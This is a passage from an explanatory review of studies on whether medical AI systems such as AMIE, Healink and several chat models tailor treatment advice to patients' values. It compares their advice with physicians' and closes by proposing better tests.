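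The Boston patients, who did have something at stake, mostly rated their chats with AMIE favourably. On a standard British questionnaire about doctors, fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable answer to any question. They were less sure whether AMIE was honest and would keep their information confidential, and many gave neutral answers on both.

On four of the questions, however, more than 20% of the patients said that they couldn't rate AMIE, that the question didn't apply, or that AMIE hadn't done what was being rated. The four included questions about involving the patient in treatment decisions and providing an appropriate treatment plan. Brodeur and colleagues never showed patients AMIE's full plan, so these responses are not surprising. The good ratings are therefore weak evidence that the plans were patient-centred.

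In Boston, the doctors' plans were rated more practical, but that doesn't show they were more patient-centred either, because the rating covered what the clinic could carry out, not what the patient could manage.

AMIE may have made the doctors' own visits more patient-centred. In interviews, ten doctors said they had the impression that patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more time for counselling and deciding together. The study had no comparison group of patients who had not chatted with AMIE.

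### More complete answers

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, tested Healink, a system that answers patients' follow-up questions after treatment. Healink looks up the patient's prescriptions and earlier records before it answers, and it can run on different language models. Sixteen physicians, who did not know the source of each answer, scored Healink's answers to 85 real questions from Chinese clinics and the answers the patients' doctors had written.

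The physicians scored only accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 3. Healink's average accuracy was between 2.35 and 2.49, depending on the underlying model, compared with 2.28 for the doctors. Its lead on completeness was larger, with averages of 2.27 to 2.44 compared with 2.05. Guan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the doctors' limited time, since they were handling 40 to 60 such questions per shift.

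According to the paper's summary, Healink won on authoritativeness and safety in the blinded evaluation, but the physicians didn't score either one separately, or score how well an answer suited the patient's wishes. Using the patient's records does make Healink's answers more patient-centred in one way, because they can account for the patient's other drugs. But a prescription record won't show that someone dreads needles or hopes to have a baby. Only two of the 85 questions came from dermatology.

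### Does the advice change with the patient's wishes?

A more direct test is to keep the medical facts the same, change what the patient wants, and see whether the advice changes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) did this with two written cases, one of a patient on chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions. One included no patient wishes, and the other 12 each added a statement from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller."

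Four models gave advice and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided in advance whether the advice should become more or less aggressive.

| Model | Rating with no wishes given | Average change, in points | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
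| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Every answer from all four models mentioned the patient's wishes, even when the advice hardly changed. A phrase like "given your preference for fewer side effects" is therefore not proof that the preference affected the advice.

Basu describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but this must be a mistake. The largest possible change is 4 points, so changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of it. Small changes may also be appropriate, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whether or not he prefers natural remedies. Claude and Gemini also started at an average of 2, so they could become only one point more conservative.

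The study is best treated as a pilot because it had only two cases, the models rated their own advice, and no clinician checked whether the treatment had really changed. Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering didn't help. Asking it to score each treatment on several criteria raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance.

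*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how twelve models and 25 American physicians answered 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options that favoured different values. The values were autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and each physician answered every dilemma once.

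With three of the models, the researchers also rewrote the sentences that described the ethical conflict. The recommendation changed less than 9% of the time when they reworded the sentences and 23% of the time when they reversed the meaning. The models were therefore responding to more than wording, but they usually kept the same recommendation after a reversal. Keeping it would sometimes be right, because another value may still outweigh the one that changed.

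To estimate how much weight a model or physician gave each value, the researchers marked every option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). They then found the weights that best predicted the choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum of (weight of each value × option 1's mark minus option 2's mark)

Suppose the man with psoriasis has clearly said that he doesn't want injections. An injection promotes benefit (+1) but violates autonomy (−1). A tablet is neutral on benefit (0) and promotes autonomy (+1). The log-odds of recommending the injection are then the weight of benefit minus twice the weight of autonomy. If both weights are 1, the log-odds are −1, which gives a 27% chance of recommending the injection. If the weight of autonomy falls to 0.25, the chance rises to 62%.

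Physicians as a group gave autonomy about 44% of the total weight. Four of the models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave it only 6% to 13%. The other eight models were within the range of individual physicians.

The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers marked the options. When other physicians marked the options again, the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, which makes this finding more reliable than any single percentage.

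The models were also much more consistent than the physicians. 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for a second opinion.

### Do doctors weigh the options better?

In *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, Parsons (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Parsons, who teaches medicine at the University of Virginia, thinks that models do well at diagnosis because it is largely pattern matching, but that choosing a treatment depends on knowing the patient.

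Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the cancer does, and he once watched radiation wear down a friend. His doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons writes that a model could give both men the same statistics, but their doctors know each man personally.

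The example doesn't show that a model would get either man's plan wrong. Tomás's heart failure would be in his medical record, and a model could ask about his fears. In the AMIE trial, specialists and actors more often favoured the model on criteria that included these skills, which is evidence against the claim that doctors in general do this better.

These results are weaker evidence against Parsons's claim about doctors who know their patients, because the PCPs in the trial were meeting the actors for the first time. The PCPs' ratings on shared decision-making improved relative to AMIE's over the three visits, which fits his view that familiarity helps. But many patients see whichever doctor is free, as some did in Boston, and that doctor may have no more information about them than a model would.

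Basu's results partly support Parsons, since telling a model what the patient wants didn't always change its advice much. But no doctors took the same test, and doctors don't always put the patient's wishes first either. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' own beliefs explained regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did, so Marcus might have received different advice from another doctor.

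Researchers could give Basu's test to both dermatologists and models. They could write three versions of the psoriasis case, in which the man accepts injections, is nervous about them or refuses them, and see whose plans change appropriately. Testing the value of familiarity would require real patients. Each patient's own dermatologist would write one plan, and a model would write another after reading the patient's record and asking its own questions. The patients could then choose between the plans without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers could check a few months later whether they had kept to the treatment.
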